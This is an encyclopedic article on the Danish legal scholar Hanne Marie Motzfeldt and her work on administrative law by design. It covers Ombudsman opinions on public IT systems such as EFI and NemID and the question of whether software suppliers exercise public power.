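# Hanne Marie Motzfeldt: career and work on the law of digital public administration in Denmark

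## Career, university posts and the Danish legal setting

Hanne Marie Motzfeldt is professor of administrative law and digitalisation at the Faculty of Law, University of Copenhagen. She studies what happens to administrative law, the rules that bind public authorities in their dealings with citizens, when an authority leaves part of its casework to software. Her central theme is administrative law by design, the duty of Danish authorities to build and use IT systems that support compliance with the law. The duty grew out of opinions by the Parliamentary Ombudsman, an official whom parliament elects to review public authorities. In much of her writing, she works out the rule behind those opinions and how far it applies. By 2024 there were so many of these opinions that Motzfeldt (2024), in *An emerging new sub-discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, suggested that a new discipline had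 emerged, which she called digital administrative law.

Her more recent research draws heavily on EU law. A speaker biography from the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren also lists data protection, information security and the digital rights of vulnerable citizens among her fields, such as the rights of people with disabilities who need accessible public websites.

### University posts

Motzfeldt holds a PhD and an LLM (a master's degree in law). She has written about software in public administration since at least 2015, when she published an article in the journal *Nordisk Administrativt Tidsskrift* on the Ombudsman's demand for value-based design. Two more articles followed in 2016, one on the transfer of public power in IT development and the other on the supervision of casework software that authorities buy off the shelf.

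By May 2018 at the latest, Motzfeldt was associate professor (*lektor*) in the law department of Aarhus University. She is listed with that title on an essay from the months before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, co-written with Kim Østergaard, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark. *Databeskyttelsesforordningen og Det Digitale Indre Marked* ("The Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Single Market") argues against reading the GDPR only as a law about privacy rights. The GDPR left the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data much as they were in the 1995 directive, but it added a heavier duty to document compliance, a wider duty to inform people, stricter conditions for consent, and large fines. The essay argues that all four additions served to make Europeans feel safe using digital services. The European Commission had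 reported that only 22% of people fully trusted search engines, social networks and e-mail services, and it saw trust as a condition for a digital economy. The argument is compatible with the rights reading, since a rule can build trust by protecting rights, and Motzfeldt and Østergaard ask only that lawyers keep the economic purpose in view as well.

The duty to document compliance connects this essay to her main subject. It requires an organisation to set up procedures in advance and be able to show that they work, instead of waiting for complaints. In her 2024 lecture, Motzfeldt found this approach strikingly similar to the Ombudsman's principles for public IT, and she considered EU law as one possible influence on those principles.

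Motzfeldt probably moved to Copenhagen in the winter of 2018–19. *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* (Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen, 2018), published on 1 October 2018, still gave her address as Aarhus University's centre for legal informatics, and the University of Copenhagen's research portal marks it as published outside the university. The portal's entry for *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning*, a talk on digital-ready legislation from 13 March 2019, lists it under Copenhagen's Centre for Information and Innovation Law.

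In March 2021 Motzfeldt, then an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen, spoke in *GovTechTalks*, the University of Groningen's online series on digital government and society. A year later she joined a University of Copenhagen working group on how students manage research data. The university's entry for that post, *Medlem af arbejdsgruppen for Research Data Management for studerende på KU*, lists her affiliation as the Centre for Legal Studies in Welfare and Market.

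Motzfeldt became a professor between March 2021 and late 2023. *Udviklingsjurister er afgørende for it i det offentlige* ("Development lawyers are crucial for public-sector IT"), an interview in the magazine of the Danish law firm Horten, introduced her in late 2023 as professor of administrative law and digitalisation. The University of Copenhagen's staff directory, *Find a researcher at the Faculty of Law*, also lists her as professor. In March 2024 she was a visiting professor at LUM University in Bari, Italy, hosted by the law professor Angelo Giuseppe Orofino, and in that capacity she lectured on digital administrative law at the University of Campobasso on 20 March.

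### Co-authors

Motzfeldt co-writes much of her work, with several collaborators from outside Copenhagen. Ayo Næsborg-Andersen is associate professor of law at the University of Southern Denmark and works on the overlap between data protection law and human rights. The university's *Completed projects* dates her doctoral project, on human rights in national administrative law, to April 2014. Azad Taheri Abkenar published a Danish book in 2017 on the transfer of public power to private bodies, a subject Motzfeldt had written about the year before.

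Motzfeldt and three others wrote a book for lawyers in public IT projects, which appeared in 2024. Jøren Ullits, associate professor at the University of Southern Denmark, studies how to build digital systems that comply with administrative and data protection law. Jens Kjellerup is a programmer and chief consultant in the municipality of Ballerup, near Copenhagen. Emilie Loiborg is a lawyer at Horten, where she advises on administrative law, data protection and data ethics, and she teaches at the University of Copenhagen as an external lecturer.

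### Why the Ombudsman shapes the law

Denmark digitised its public administration early and thoroughly, and the United Nations ranked it ninth in the world for e-government in 2016. Public authorities share data through a network of common databases, and citizens have one official digital mailbox. Four acts from 2012 to 2015 obliged people to use online self-service for matters ranging from day-care applications to divorce, unless they obtain a dispensation. Legal scholars had little part in this. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen contrast Denmark with Norway, whose administration developed alongside Denmark's under the Danish king. Norwegian legal scholars researched digitisation extensively and influenced it. Because Danish scholars did not, legal problems tended to surface only when the systems were already running.

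They did not often reach the courts either. Denmark has no administrative courts, the specialised courts where citizens of many European countries challenge public decisions. The ordinary courts can review an authority's decision, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, and very few people bring them. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen also mention a general Danish reluctance towards judicial review, though they present these explanations only as probable. A complaint to the Ombudsman is free, and the office can also open an investigation on its own initiative.

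The Ombudsman's opinions are not binding, but authorities generally follow them, so lawyers treat them as a source of law. In an influential commentary on the Public Administration Act, Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen counted citations to more than 700 Ombudsman opinions and fewer than 300 court rulings. The ratio may differ in other areas of administrative law, but this Act governs how authorities handle cases, which is the part of the law most directly relevant to casework software.

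An Ombudsman's opinion can help develop the law as well as apply it, because general administrative law in Denmark rests partly on unwritten principles. These supplement statutes such as the Public Administration Act and the Freedom of Information Act. There are also non-binding norms of good administration, which describe proper conduct. Motzfeldt compares these norms to an incubator. The Ombudsman first criticises a practice as poor administration, over time the norm becomes a binding principle, and parliament may later write it into a statute. The citizen's right to a hearing before an authority decides the case and the authority's duty to document the basis for its decisions both developed in this way.

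Motzfeldt thinks something similar has been happening in public IT since the 1990s. She finds few sources suggesting that legislation drove the development, and the order of events suggests otherwise, since the Ombudsman's opinions came before the statutory provisions. Law that develops this way can adapt quickly to new technology, but it depends on which cases happen to reach the Ombudsman and on authorities' willingness to follow unenforceable advice.

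### Three principles behind the cases

Under the principle of legality, a public authority must have a legal basis for its actions and must follow the law in carrying them out. For example, a municipality can charge parents for day care only if a statute permits it, and it must deduct any sibling discount the rules grant.

Under the inquisitorial principle, an authority must properly establish the facts of a case before it decides. An authority that calculates someone's benefits from a wrong income figure in a shared database, without checking the figure, has failed in this duty. Motzfeldt regards flawed data as an increasingly important problem because many authorities use the same databases for partly or fully automated decisions and do not systematically check the data beforehand.

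The third idea is that the rules of administrative law are technology-neutral, meaning they apply in the same way whether an authority handles a case on paper or by computer, unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. In a 1997 case, an authority's computer system sent automated letters to citizens without storing them. The authority had neglected its ordinary duties to document and file, which also applied to those letters.

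Technology neutrality protects citizens from losing a right merely because nobody programmed it into the system, but it does not provide a method for applying existing rules to software. A rule requiring an official to hear the citizen before deciding depends on the official noticing when to do so, and somebody has to work out how a program should meet the same requirement. Niels Fenger, a former Copenhagen professor of administrative law who was Ombudsman when Motzfeldt gave her 2024 lecture, has described the task as a search for a "legal toolbox" that still makes sense under new technology.

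### From electronic paper to automatic decisions

How much that search matters depends on what the software does. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen begin by distinguishing inward activity, such as messages between colleagues in the same office, from outward activity, which reaches citizens. Lawyers worry mostly about outward activity. In their account, Danish digital government moved from inward to outward activity in three stages, and they call the last two together the second generation.

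The first stage, known as electronic paper, ran from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Databases replaced filing cabinets, computers replaced typewriters, and electronic messages replaced letters. The software remained a tool, and an official still had to start every step. It could cause legal problems, as the unstored letters of 1997 show, but these were mostly about procedure, such as what the authority had filed or whether a document needed a handwritten signature.

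Decision-support systems belong to the second stage. The shift towards them began in the 1990s, and Danish authorities increasingly adopted them in the 2000s, above all in taxation and environmental administration. Such a system prepares a case for an official, who is supposed to check or adapt the result. It typically collects information from the citizen through an online form, adds more from public databases, and produces a calculation or a draft letter. In day care, a widely used system receives the parents' application, fetches their income from an official database and calculates what they should pay after deductions and sibling discounts.

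Decision-making systems, which arrived in the 2010s, handle individual cases without an official. The software opens, processes and decides the case, informs the citizen and, where possible, carries out the decision. Taxation is again the standard Danish example. The system gathers data from employers and banks, calculates the tax and withdraws it from the citizen's salary.

The last two stages are less distinct than their names suggest, because the difference between them depends on the official's review. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen acknowledge that the influence of a decision-support system depends on how far people actually control its calculations and assessments. An official who approves each draft unread has, in practice, left the decision to the system. The type of technology does not determine the stage, since a system in either one may use fixed rules written by a programmer or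 machine learning, in which the software derives its rules from data.

The step from the first stage to the later ones matters more to a lawyer. A poor filing system makes it harder for an official to follow the law, but they can still reach the right result. Once the software calculates the payment or decides the case, a programming mistake directly affects the substance of the decision, and the system repeats it for every citizen whose case meets the same conditions.

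## The duty to design public IT systems so that they follow the law

Preventing a programming mistake before a system goes live is easier than correcting the resulting decisions one by one. Under the principle of administrative law by design, authorities have a duty to prevent such mistakes. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen describe it as an approach in which an authority considers statutes and unwritten principles of administrative law throughout a system's life, from development to upgrades and replacement. The authority must build the rules into the technology and into the working practices and organisation around it. The approach is related to value-sensitive design, in which developers decide what human values a technology should respect before they build it. Motzfeldt presented the principle to an international readership in 2017 in *The Danish Principle of Administrative Law by Design*,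 an article in the journal *European Public Law*.

Working practices matter because the software may lack something the law requires. Section 8 of the Public Administration Act allows citizens to have someone else act for them in a case, but public self-service systems often have no function for a power of attorney. Motzfeldt finds that the Ombudsman has consistently called for such a function, and for another way to contact the authority when a system lacks one.

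The goal of administrative law by design is a system that supports compliance, and the good administration impact assessment is the method for reaching it. The assessment is meant to give the people on a project knowledge of which rules apply. Before an authority builds or buys a system, it lists the types of case the system will affect and the steps in each case, and then finds the rules for each step. For day care, the list might include new applications, changes in income and the arrival of a sibling. For a change in income, the authority would note how to recalculate the payment and when it must hear the parents first. The designers then work from this list.

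### Why a bad system is no excuse

Motzfeldt bases her argument on two positions that she finds in several leading opinions: that administrative law is technology-neutral, and that each authority is responsible for organising its work so that it can comply with the law. An authority therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its IT system made compliance impossible, as authorities had tried to do in various cases.

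Concluding that an authority must design its systems to prevent breaches requires a further step. In principle, an authority with a poor system could still obey the law if its officials caught and corrected every mistake. The Ombudsman goes further largely for the practical reason that authorities can best ensure compliance by identifying the rules early and building them into their systems. This argument is strongest for systems that decide cases without an official, because nobody is there to catch mistakes. The earliest cases, however, involved much simpler software.

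### From search functions to EFI

In 2003 the Ombudsman began investigating how the police handled requests to postpone fines, pay them in instalments or have them cancelled. The police could not find the cases that the Ombudsman wanted to see, because their system normally located a case by the person it concerned. The office examined 75 cases instead. A letter of May 2005 describes the office's findings and is included in the Ombudsman's 2014 opinion on a tax system, *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav i forbindelse med udviklingen af SKATs IT-system, EFI*. The police had neglected basic duties, such as taking notes and keeping exact copies of letters. For other rules, including the right to a hearing, the files did not show whether the police had complied. The Ombudsman could not even check whether the decisions had a legal basis.

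The University of Copenhagen's files on student grants had a similar defect, which the Ombudsman criticised in 2006 in opinion FOB 2006.390. Staff could search the files only by a student's national identification number, not by subject or by the legal provision behind a decision. The Ombudsman doubted that the university could maintain a uniform practice, since equal treatment requires officials to know earlier decisions or be able to find them.

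Although both systems were only electronic paper, careful officials could hardly have made up for the missing search function, because they had no good way to find the cases they needed to compare. This supports the design duty more directly than the practical argument does, because some design choices leave officials unable to follow the law.

EFI (*Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem*, "one common recovery system") was a much larger project. The tax authorities wanted it to replace ten systems for collecting debts to the public sector and to automate steps such as deducting money from a debtor's wages. The Ombudsman learned of the plan from a bill in 2005 and asked the Ministry of Taxation how it would ensure that the system followed administrative law. The ministry answered that the project could draw on legal expertise if needed. Almost nine years passed before the Ombudsman received a full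 description of how the system would comply, and by then part of EFI was already running. The ministry also conceded that nobody seemed to have documented compliance during development.

On 29 August 2014, in the opinion numbered FOB 2014-24, the Ombudsman set out what responsible development requires:

- The authority starts with an overview of the types of case and the processes that the system will cover.
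- It establishes which rules apply to them, both the procedural rules and the substantive rules that determine the result.
- It decides, with great care, how to design the system so that it can follow those rules in the various courses a case might take.
- It has the relevant legal expertise available in all important phases, such as the requirements specification, the design and the tests.

Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen treat these steps as the origin of the good administration impact assessment. In 2014 the Ombudsman wrote that legal expertise would "as a rule" be necessary, and by 2022 the office listed such expertise without that qualification. This requirement is also the starting point for what Motzfeldt calls the development and operations lawyer. (Her 2024 lecture dates the requirement to 2024, evidently a slip for 2014.) The authority remains responsible for systems it buys ready-made,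 and the doctrine of delegation separately limits what it may leave to the supplier.

Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen write that casework in EFI violated debt-recovery legislation, the Data Protection Act and the right to a hearing. The Ombudsman did not go that far in the 2014 opinion, leaving the question to individual cases and finding no immediate grounds to dispute the ministry's assurance that EFI would handle cases lawfully. Later events support the harsher view. In 2022 the Ombudsman referred to a series of errors in EFI that had led to its closure. Gøtze's *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (2024) cites an estimate of 1.5 billion kroner (about 200 million euros) for the clean-up.

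The same steps also appeared in official guidance. Repeated problems with new systems led the Ombudsman to open another case, *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav ved indførelse af nye offentlige IT-systemer* (2014), in which the Agency for Digitisation and the Ministry of Justice agreed that authorities needed broad guidance. By 2018 the agency was telling authorities to map the "legal environment" of a digital solution from the start.

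### Duties after the launch

On 20 June 2022 the Ombudsman published two opinions on the tax administration, FOB 2022-11 and FOB 2022-12. (A footnote in Motzfeldt's lecture numbers them as 2023 cases.) The second opinion, *Opgradering af Skatteforvaltningens ESDH-system* (2022), concerned an upgrade of the electronic filing system. The new version had more than 9,000 users and took over 35 million cases from the old one. The Ombudsman wrote that an authority must carry out the necessary legal analysis for an upgrade too, and that after the launch it should check whether the system supports the law as intended, including whether old problems have gone away and whether new ones have appeared.

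Motzfeldt derives from the 2022 opinions a duty to test a new or updated system sufficiently before it goes into use and a duty to monitor it continuously afterwards. The upgrade opinion clearly supports the duty to monitor, although the Ombudsman used the mild word *bør* ("should"). A separate duty to test has less support and rests more on Motzfeldt's reading, because the opinion mentions tests only as one of the phases in which legal expertise must be available. Her reading is sensible, since requiring legal expertise during tests would have little point if the authority could skip the tests.

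### How a wrong rental figure travels

The first of the two opinions, Ombudsmanden's *Udviklingen af it-systemet Deleøkonomisk Indberetningsløsning* (2022), dealt with the Shared Economy Reporting System, which makes no decisions. Platforms such as Airbnb use it to report what people earn from letting homes, cars and boats. Landlords benefit from the reporting because certain tax allowances depend on it. The landlord obtains a code from the tax administration, and the platform reports the year's gross rent under that code.

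The reporting system forwards the figure to the eIncome register, a public database of people's income from many sources. The tax administration uses it for the annual tax assessment, and other authorities use it to decide on cash assistance, pensions and housing benefit. According to Motzfeldt, the reporting system interacts through eIncome with systems at more than 150 other public bodies.

Suppose a platform reports 60,000 kroner for a landlord who earned 6,000. The error is there before any authority opens a case. The landlord may pay too much tax and lose housing benefit because two authorities correctly applied their rules to the same wrong figure. The landlord might notice the error in the online tax account, where the tax administration displays the data. But under the inquisitorial principle, the authority must establish the facts, and with so many authorities involved, each may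 assume that another has checked.

The agency that developed the reporting system had listed 19 administrative law requirements. It had marked the right to a hearing and the duty to give reasons as not relevant because the system made no decisions. The Ombudsman rejected this reasoning because the data would be used in decisions elsewhere. The agency therefore had to consider where in the chain and in which system the authorities' compliance with these requirements would be ensured, and who would be responsible for it. It could settle the division of labour in talks with the other authorities. The Ombudsman did not prescribe a check at any particular point, but gave the agency until 1 November 2022 to explain its view of the criticism.

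In the opinion, the Ombudsman identified a gap in planning but had not examined how the system worked in practice, and so had no basis for saying that any actual harm had occurred. In its impact assessment, the agency went through the rules one by one but missed the problem because it assessed only its own system. Motzfeldt concludes that an authority must now also map the existing systems to which a new one will connect.

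### The Ombudsman cites the scholars

Both 2022 opinions quote a sentence from *Digital forvaltning* ("Digital administration"), which Motzfeldt and Azad Taheri Abkenar published in 2019. In it, they write that authorities have a duty to actively build and use technologies in ways that enable and contribute to lawful administration, and they find solid support for this duty in administrative regulations, practice and the assumptions behind legislation.

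Motzfeldt compares this exchange with the 1970s, when scholars and the Ombudsman together shaped rules that parliament later wrote into the Public Administration Act. The quotation shows that the Ombudsman accepts her account of the duty. It is weaker as independent support for that account, because she and Taheri Abkenar had relied partly on the Ombudsman's own practice. In the upgrade opinion, the other sources for the general requirements are earlier Ombudsman opinions, an article by the Ombudsman, a Ministry of Justice memo and agency guidance, but no court judgments. Motzfeldt herself left the legal status open in 2024, when she wrote that the pattern in the cases had developed, or was about to develop, into binding principles.

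### What drove the new rules

In the same lecture, Motzfeldt asks why the Ombudsman developed these rules. The Ombudsman's opinions base them on technology neutrality and the authority's responsibility, but she thinks the underlying reasons may be different. She mainly suggests the combination of norms of good administration and the responsibility of public leaders. Those norms require an authority to organise itself so that its work is lawful and efficient. Ministers and other leaders must also give proper instructions, supervise their organisations and make sure that their staff are qualified. Once officials do their work through IT systems, it is natural to extend that responsibility to the systems.

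She illustrates this with an answer the Minister of Health gave to a parliamentary committee about Cura, a flawed healthcare IT system. The minister wrote that regions, municipalities and private treatment centres were responsible for having sound IT systems and training their employees to use them. The answer shows that a minister saw software as a matter of organisational responsibility, but it is not direct evidence of what influenced the Ombudsman. Motzfeldt says only that it "suggests" a link.

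The other possible influence Motzfeldt identifies is EU technology law. Article 24 of the GDPR, for example, similarly requires organisations to assess the risk of unlawful data processing, take measures against it and keep the processing under review. Motzfeldt acknowledges that no recent legal source applies EU technology law by analogy in Danish administrative law, so any influence would be hidden. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years after the EFI opinion and more than a decade after the police investigation began, which also limits how much it could explain. It is a more plausible influence on the monitoring duty of 2022.

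Motzfeldt's case that Danish legislation did not drive the development is stronger. Section 1(2) of the Freedom of Information Act, which requires authorities to promote openness when they choose and develop IT systems, dates only from 2013. By then the Ombudsman had been criticising poor search functions for years. She therefore sees the provision as a codification that may also have encouraged the later development.

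### Does technology-neutral law still hold?

Michael Gøtze, also at Copenhagen's Faculty of Law, doubts the argument's basic premise. He contends that digitisation is changing the content of administrative law, and that the change comes from parliament. In 2018 the political parties agreed that new legislation should be "digitally ready", which means, among other things, preferring objective criteria to discretion where a case needs no professional judgement. A computer can easily apply an age limit or an income threshold, but not a rule that depends on what is reasonable for a particular family. Gøtze fears that legislation written this way will leave less room for differences between citizens.

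His most concrete example is property tax. Denmark has about 2.3 million property owners, and in September 2023 the tax authorities began issuing preliminary valuations from a new digital system. Many were plainly wrong. The valuations could affect what owners paid, but under the legislation owners could not complain until they received a final valuation. The Ombudsman could criticise the authorities' data checks but has no power to review legislation.

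The example is compatible with Motzfeldt's position, since she accepts that a statute can depart from technology neutrality, but it shows how little the principle protects when parliament passes such a statute. Administrative law by design requires a system to support the law, whatever its content. If parliament has postponed the right to complain, a system can meet this requirement without offering a complaint procedure. With digitally ready legislation, lawmakers also fit the law to the computer rather than the reverse. The Ombudsman's list of steps allows for this, as the 2022 version includes considering whether to seek rule changes that would better support automated casework.

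Gøtze has less evidence for his wider claim that discretion is in general decline. He infers it from the aims of the agreement and from an official report that ministries increasingly follow the advice on digitally ready legislation, but he does not compare the number of discretionary rules before and after 2018. The agreement also leaves room for discretion in areas such as the removal of children from their parents. He has shown that parliament has weakened rights to suit a digital system at least once, but not how common this is.

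### Do authorities follow the principles?

Authorities may largely follow a rule on paper without it having much effect on their work. Andersen and Røhl (2021) examined this problem in *Offentlige myndigheder, digitalisering og god forvaltning: Holder de loven? Holder loven?* (the subtitle means "Do they keep the law? Does the law hold up?"). They compared the legal requirements with what 43 people in and around Danish state and municipal authorities said in interviews between July 2018 and April 2019. The interviewees included managers responsible for digital casework, outside consultants and senior decision-makers. The researchers identified 29 themes in the interviews and studied two in depth. These were the duty to give reasons for decisions, which is explicit in the Public Administration Act, and the continuous quality assurance of IT systems, for which there were hardly any clear legal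 sources at the time.

More than half of the interviewees brought up the duty to give reasons. Several authorities kept many standard passages, sometimes hundreds, which their systems combined into an explanation for each citizen. The combined text could be hard to understand, or even wrong, when every passage in it was correct. Some authorities had avoided advanced machine learning because it would make decisions harder to explain. Others were stricter than the law requires and believed, for example, that the reasons could not refer to information elsewhere.

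Quality assurance looked much weaker. The interviewees took it for granted that they had to update a system when legislation changed, but only a minority brought up quality assurance beyond that, and they often talked about whether websites were running. None described systematic documentation of quality checks. Andersen and Røhl conclude that practice was unsystematic and that people saw quality assurance more as a matter of IT professionalism than of law.

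The study's sample may not be representative, because the researchers found interviewees by asking earlier ones for names. They also recorded what people said about their work without observing it or inspecting the systems. A company owned by the national association of municipalities paid for part of the research, although the researchers saw no conflict of interest. Still, the study matters for Motzfeldt's work because authorities paid attention to a written duty and tended to overlook one that they would have had to derive from general principles. This makes it useful for scholars and the Ombudsman to state the design duties explicitly. The interviews took place before the Ombudsman spelled out the monitoring duty in 2022, so they cannot show whether spelling it out helped.

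Explicit rules do not always ensure that public IT systems follow the law. The right to representation was in the Public Administration Act long before the agency launched the Shared Economy Reporting System, knowing that the system did not support it. The Ombudsman called this very regrettable. In *Skatteforvaltningens langvarige udfordringer* (2026), the Ombudsman found that such problems were still widespread in the tax administration's systems and that full compliance would take more time. The Ombudsman saw the long delay as an illustration of how leaving out legal requirements at the start harms citizens' rights and uses up public resources.

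## Private suppliers and the transfer of public power through software

An authority can answer for an IT system only if it knows what the system does, and Danish authorities have not always known this. In 2015 the Minister for Taxation told parliament that the tax authorities had lost control of the more than 200 systems they used. The suppliers held most of the knowledge about how the data and work processes fitted together, and the documentation was often poor. This made it hard for the authorities to change supplier, adapt the systems to new legislation or make sure they followed the law. The same year the National Police gave up inviting bids for work on several key systems because the documentation was so poor that only the original supplier could have bid.

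Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen consider the problem constitutional as well as practical. In a companion paper from 2018, *Digitalisation and the (Unintended) illegal outsourcing of legislative and administrative power*, they write that decision-making power had to some extent passed "unofficially" to private suppliers. (That paper dates the minister's report to 2014.) Whether this was illegal depends on the doctrine of delegation.

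### What a company may do for an authority

Under this unwritten doctrine, public power may pass to a private body only if a statute clearly allows it. The constitution places executive power with the government, so parliament must consent before a company takes over any of it. Normally, for example, a municipality may hire a company to care for elderly people without a special statute, because this is practical work, but the company may not influence the decision on who is entitled to care.

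In the Danish chapter of a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, Motzfeldt and the research assistant Adam Hyldkrog Lindberg explain the doctrine through the chain of command. A minister who leaves a task to subordinates must supervise their work, and can instruct them and take the task back. The minister does not keep those two powers when the task goes to a company. Officials who break the law or ignore instructions can also face personal liability, while a software supplier answers to the authority only under its contract.

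Preparing a case for decision falls between providing care and deciding entitlement. Under the traditional test, as Azad Taheri Abkenar describes it, a company may do such work only if it obviously has no influence on the process or the result, which leaves little room for outsourcing. In 2013 the Ombudsman took a more permissive view. An environmental appeals board with a backlog had hired a law firm to prepare complaint cases about livestock farms and draft the decisions. The Ombudsman did not require a statute authorizing this, because the board still made the decisions, but the board had to vouch for each decision and the casework behind it, "formally and in reality". *Udvikling af automatiserede sagsbehandlingssystemer og systemudviklingsmetoder* (Hansen 2021), a master's thesis on system development and delegation, treats this opinion as the best guide to what an authority may leave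 to a software supplier.

### Why programming might count as public power

The argument in the 2018 article starts from the doctrine that no private body may exercise public power without a statute. The second premise, a factual one, is that when a system prepares or decides cases, its design and code influence how each case proceeds and ends. They affect how much tax a person pays, which day-care place a child gets and whether citizens can see the information in their own case. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen add that one could even regard the citizens' legal position as settled once the program is finished. The last premise is that settling people's legal position in this way is an exercise of public power. If these premises are correct, a supplier that resolves legal questions while writing the code is exercising public power, which is unlawful without a statute.

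For the last premise they draw on Dag Wiese Schartum, a Norwegian legal scholar at the University of Oslo. His 1993 doctoral thesis relied largely on evidence of how a Norwegian central authority turned legislation into code, as he recalls in *Fra lovtekst til programkode* ("From statutory text to program code"). Schartum calls the choices involved "legal system decisions" and regards them as an exercise of public authority. Suppose a statute grants a discount for siblings without mentioning foster children. An official would decide whether they count when a family with a foster child applied, but a developer has to decide in advance for every such family. *From Algorithmic Law to Automation-friendly Legislation*, published by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), describes at least nine steps from legal text to code and treats the whole process as legal decision-making.

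In *Rettslige systemavgjørelser*, Schartum concludes that legal system decisions can hardly be regulations under the Norwegian Public Administration Act, a status that would have required public consultation and publication. He still thinks that similar demands can and should apply to them as a matter of proper administration. In *Law and algorithms in the public domain*, Schartum (2016) considers treating parts of system development as "quasi-legislation" and looks for ways to make the work more open and more political. In these texts he is concerned with how such decisions are made, whoever makes them. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen use the concept to ask who may make them. This is a separate question, since a lawyer could accept Schartum's demand for openness without accepting that a programmer needs statutory authority to make such decisions.

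### The conditions for outsourcing

Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen would separate the legal interpretation from the programming rather than require authorities to write their own software. The authority first works out in detail how the rules apply, as part of the good administration impact assessment, and approves the result. Legal expertise must then be available throughout development and operation, so that no programmer has to resolve a legal question alone. They argue that under these conditions the programming is only a technical link between the authority's interpretation and the individual case, and transfers no public power.

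They add the condition that the contract must secure full insight into the finished system's functions. Drawing on the 2013 opinion, they argue that an authority cannot in reality vouch for decisions if it has no insight into the programming and no way to control it. If insight and control are missing, they consider the doctrine violated, however carefully the authority prepared the project. An authority that meets all the conditions needs no special statute for a decision-support or decision-making system. For simpler technology, they would require a statute only if the technology has an exceptional impact on citizens, and they give NemID as an example.

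According to Hansen, the Ombudsman also thought in the 2013 opinion that a more permanent arrangement with private parties would not generally be allowed, a limit the article does not discuss. The law firm was helping to clear a backlog, whereas a supplier may run and maintain a casework system for many years. The comparison with case preparation, if it holds, therefore supports outsourcing a system's development more strongly than leaving its operation to a company indefinitely.

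### Who could get a NemID

NemID was the digital identity that people in Denmark used for official digital mail and most public self-service systems. The company Nets DanID won the contract to develop and run it after an EU-wide tender in 2008. No statute defined who was entitled to a NemID. The rules came from a standard owned by the Agency for Digitisation and from the company's contracts, including those with municipalities whose service centres issued NemID on its behalf.

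The Ombudsman's case began in early 2015, when several elderly people in the municipality of Faxe needed a NemID to renew lease agreements through an agricultural agency's self-service system. The service centre refused them orally because they could not use and understand NemID themselves. Nets DanID had told the centres to refuse applicants when language or comprehension raised doubts, and it acknowledged that some refusals might be wrong. The municipality's citizens' adviser asked which law gave these people a right to complain. She was dissatisfied with the Ministry of Finance's answer and went to the Ombudsman that November.

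The agency explained that it and the municipalities had seen issuing NemID as a service. They thought a refusal did not change anyone's legal position, because the municipality had to serve people without a NemID in some other way. In the opinion of 15 June 2017, *Forvaltningen af NemID gav anledning til spørgsmål om tilstrækkelig lovhjemmel m.v*, the Ombudsman replied that NemID had begun as a voluntary offer but had become decisive in practice for getting up-to-date service from much of the public sector. The Ombudsman also restated the general rule that private bodies need express statutory authority to make public decisions. The agency agreed that citizens needed a clear legal framework, and the Ministry of Finance had already started work on a bill.

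The Ombudsman closed the case because legislation was on its way, and did not decide whether issuing NemID was an exercise of public power under existing law. The bill was to answer that question. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen overstate the opinion when they write that the Ombudsman found a violation of the principles of administrative law.

They also infer that if the doctrine applies to infrastructure such as NemID, it must apply to systems that prepare or decide cases. This inference is hasty. The people in Faxe had received individual refusals, and the dispute was about who could issue them, not who had written the software. A company may need a statute to refuse a named applicant but not to program a tax calculation, so the case does little to support the premise that programming is itself an exercise of public power.

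Parliament passed the NemID Act, *Lov om udstedelse af NemID med offentlig digital signatur til fysiske personer* (2018), on 8 May, and it took effect on 1 July. Under the Act, the minister appoints a private company to decide who gets a NemID. The Public Administration Act applies to those decisions, and people can complain to the Agency for Digitisation. An order under the Act, *Bekendtgørelse om udstedelse og spærring af NemID med offentlig digital signatur*, then named Nets DanID as that company. In the notes to the bill, *Forslag til Lov om udstedelse af NemID med offentlig digital signatur* (2018), the government described issuing NemID as a public task but intended to continue the existing arrangement. Nets DanID therefore kept its role, now with parliament's consent and with procedural rights for the people it refused.

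The legislation for NemID's successor, *Lov om MitID og NemLog-in* (2021), gives the agency a more prominent role. The agency itself provides MitID and ensures its operation, though it can appoint private bodies to do the work. The Public Administration Act also covers decisions made by these bodies. The agency is liable for losses caused by errors in registration or issuing unless it can show that it did not act intentionally or negligently.

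### The sickness-benefit system

A statute can settle who may decide without giving an authority insight into its software. An authority can lack this insight even when the buyer is publicly owned, as with KSD, the municipalities' system for sickness benefit. The buyer, KOMBIT, is owned by the association of Denmark's 98 municipalities and purchases IT systems for them to share. Another company, KMD, developed KSD, and KOMBIT launched it in 2019 to support and partly automate casework and payments.

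Faults in KSD delayed cases and produced incorrect hearing letters, wrong decisions and wrong payments. In autumn 2020 the Ombudsman questioned the municipalities of Herning, Holstebro and Viborg about the faults, and they had to involve KOMBIT to answer. In July 2022 the Minister of Employment, citing KOMBIT, said that one of the errors had led to wrong payments of up to 110 million kroner (about 15 million euros) to small companies and self-employed people between November 2019 and March 2022.

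The sum shows how expensive a fault in a shared system can become, but an authority's own programmers could have made the same mistake. The municipalities' dependence on KOMBIT for their answers is better evidence of the loss of insight that Motzfeldt and Lindberg describe. Motzfeldt and Lindberg acknowledge that shared purchasing has advantages and call KOMBIT's work impressive, but knowledge of the systems and their flaws accumulates at KOMBIT and its contractors. Read literally, the conditions from 2018 would require each of the 98 municipalities to approve the legal interpretation and keep its own insight into the system. The 2018 article leaves open whether they could share that work, for example through a joint legal team accountable to them all.

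### Where technical work ends

Interpretation is harder to separate from programming when a rule requires judgement. A government note on public IT, *Notat om forvaltningsretlige krav til det offentliges it-løsninger*, lists exemptions from a general rule and assessments of proportionality among the decisions that are difficult to automate. A specification for such a rule will have gaps, and whoever fills them makes legal choices, even if the choices look technical. For example, a mandatory field in an online form can prevent someone from applying. The digitally ready legislation that Gøtze criticises would ease this problem, because objective criteria leave a supplier less to interpret.

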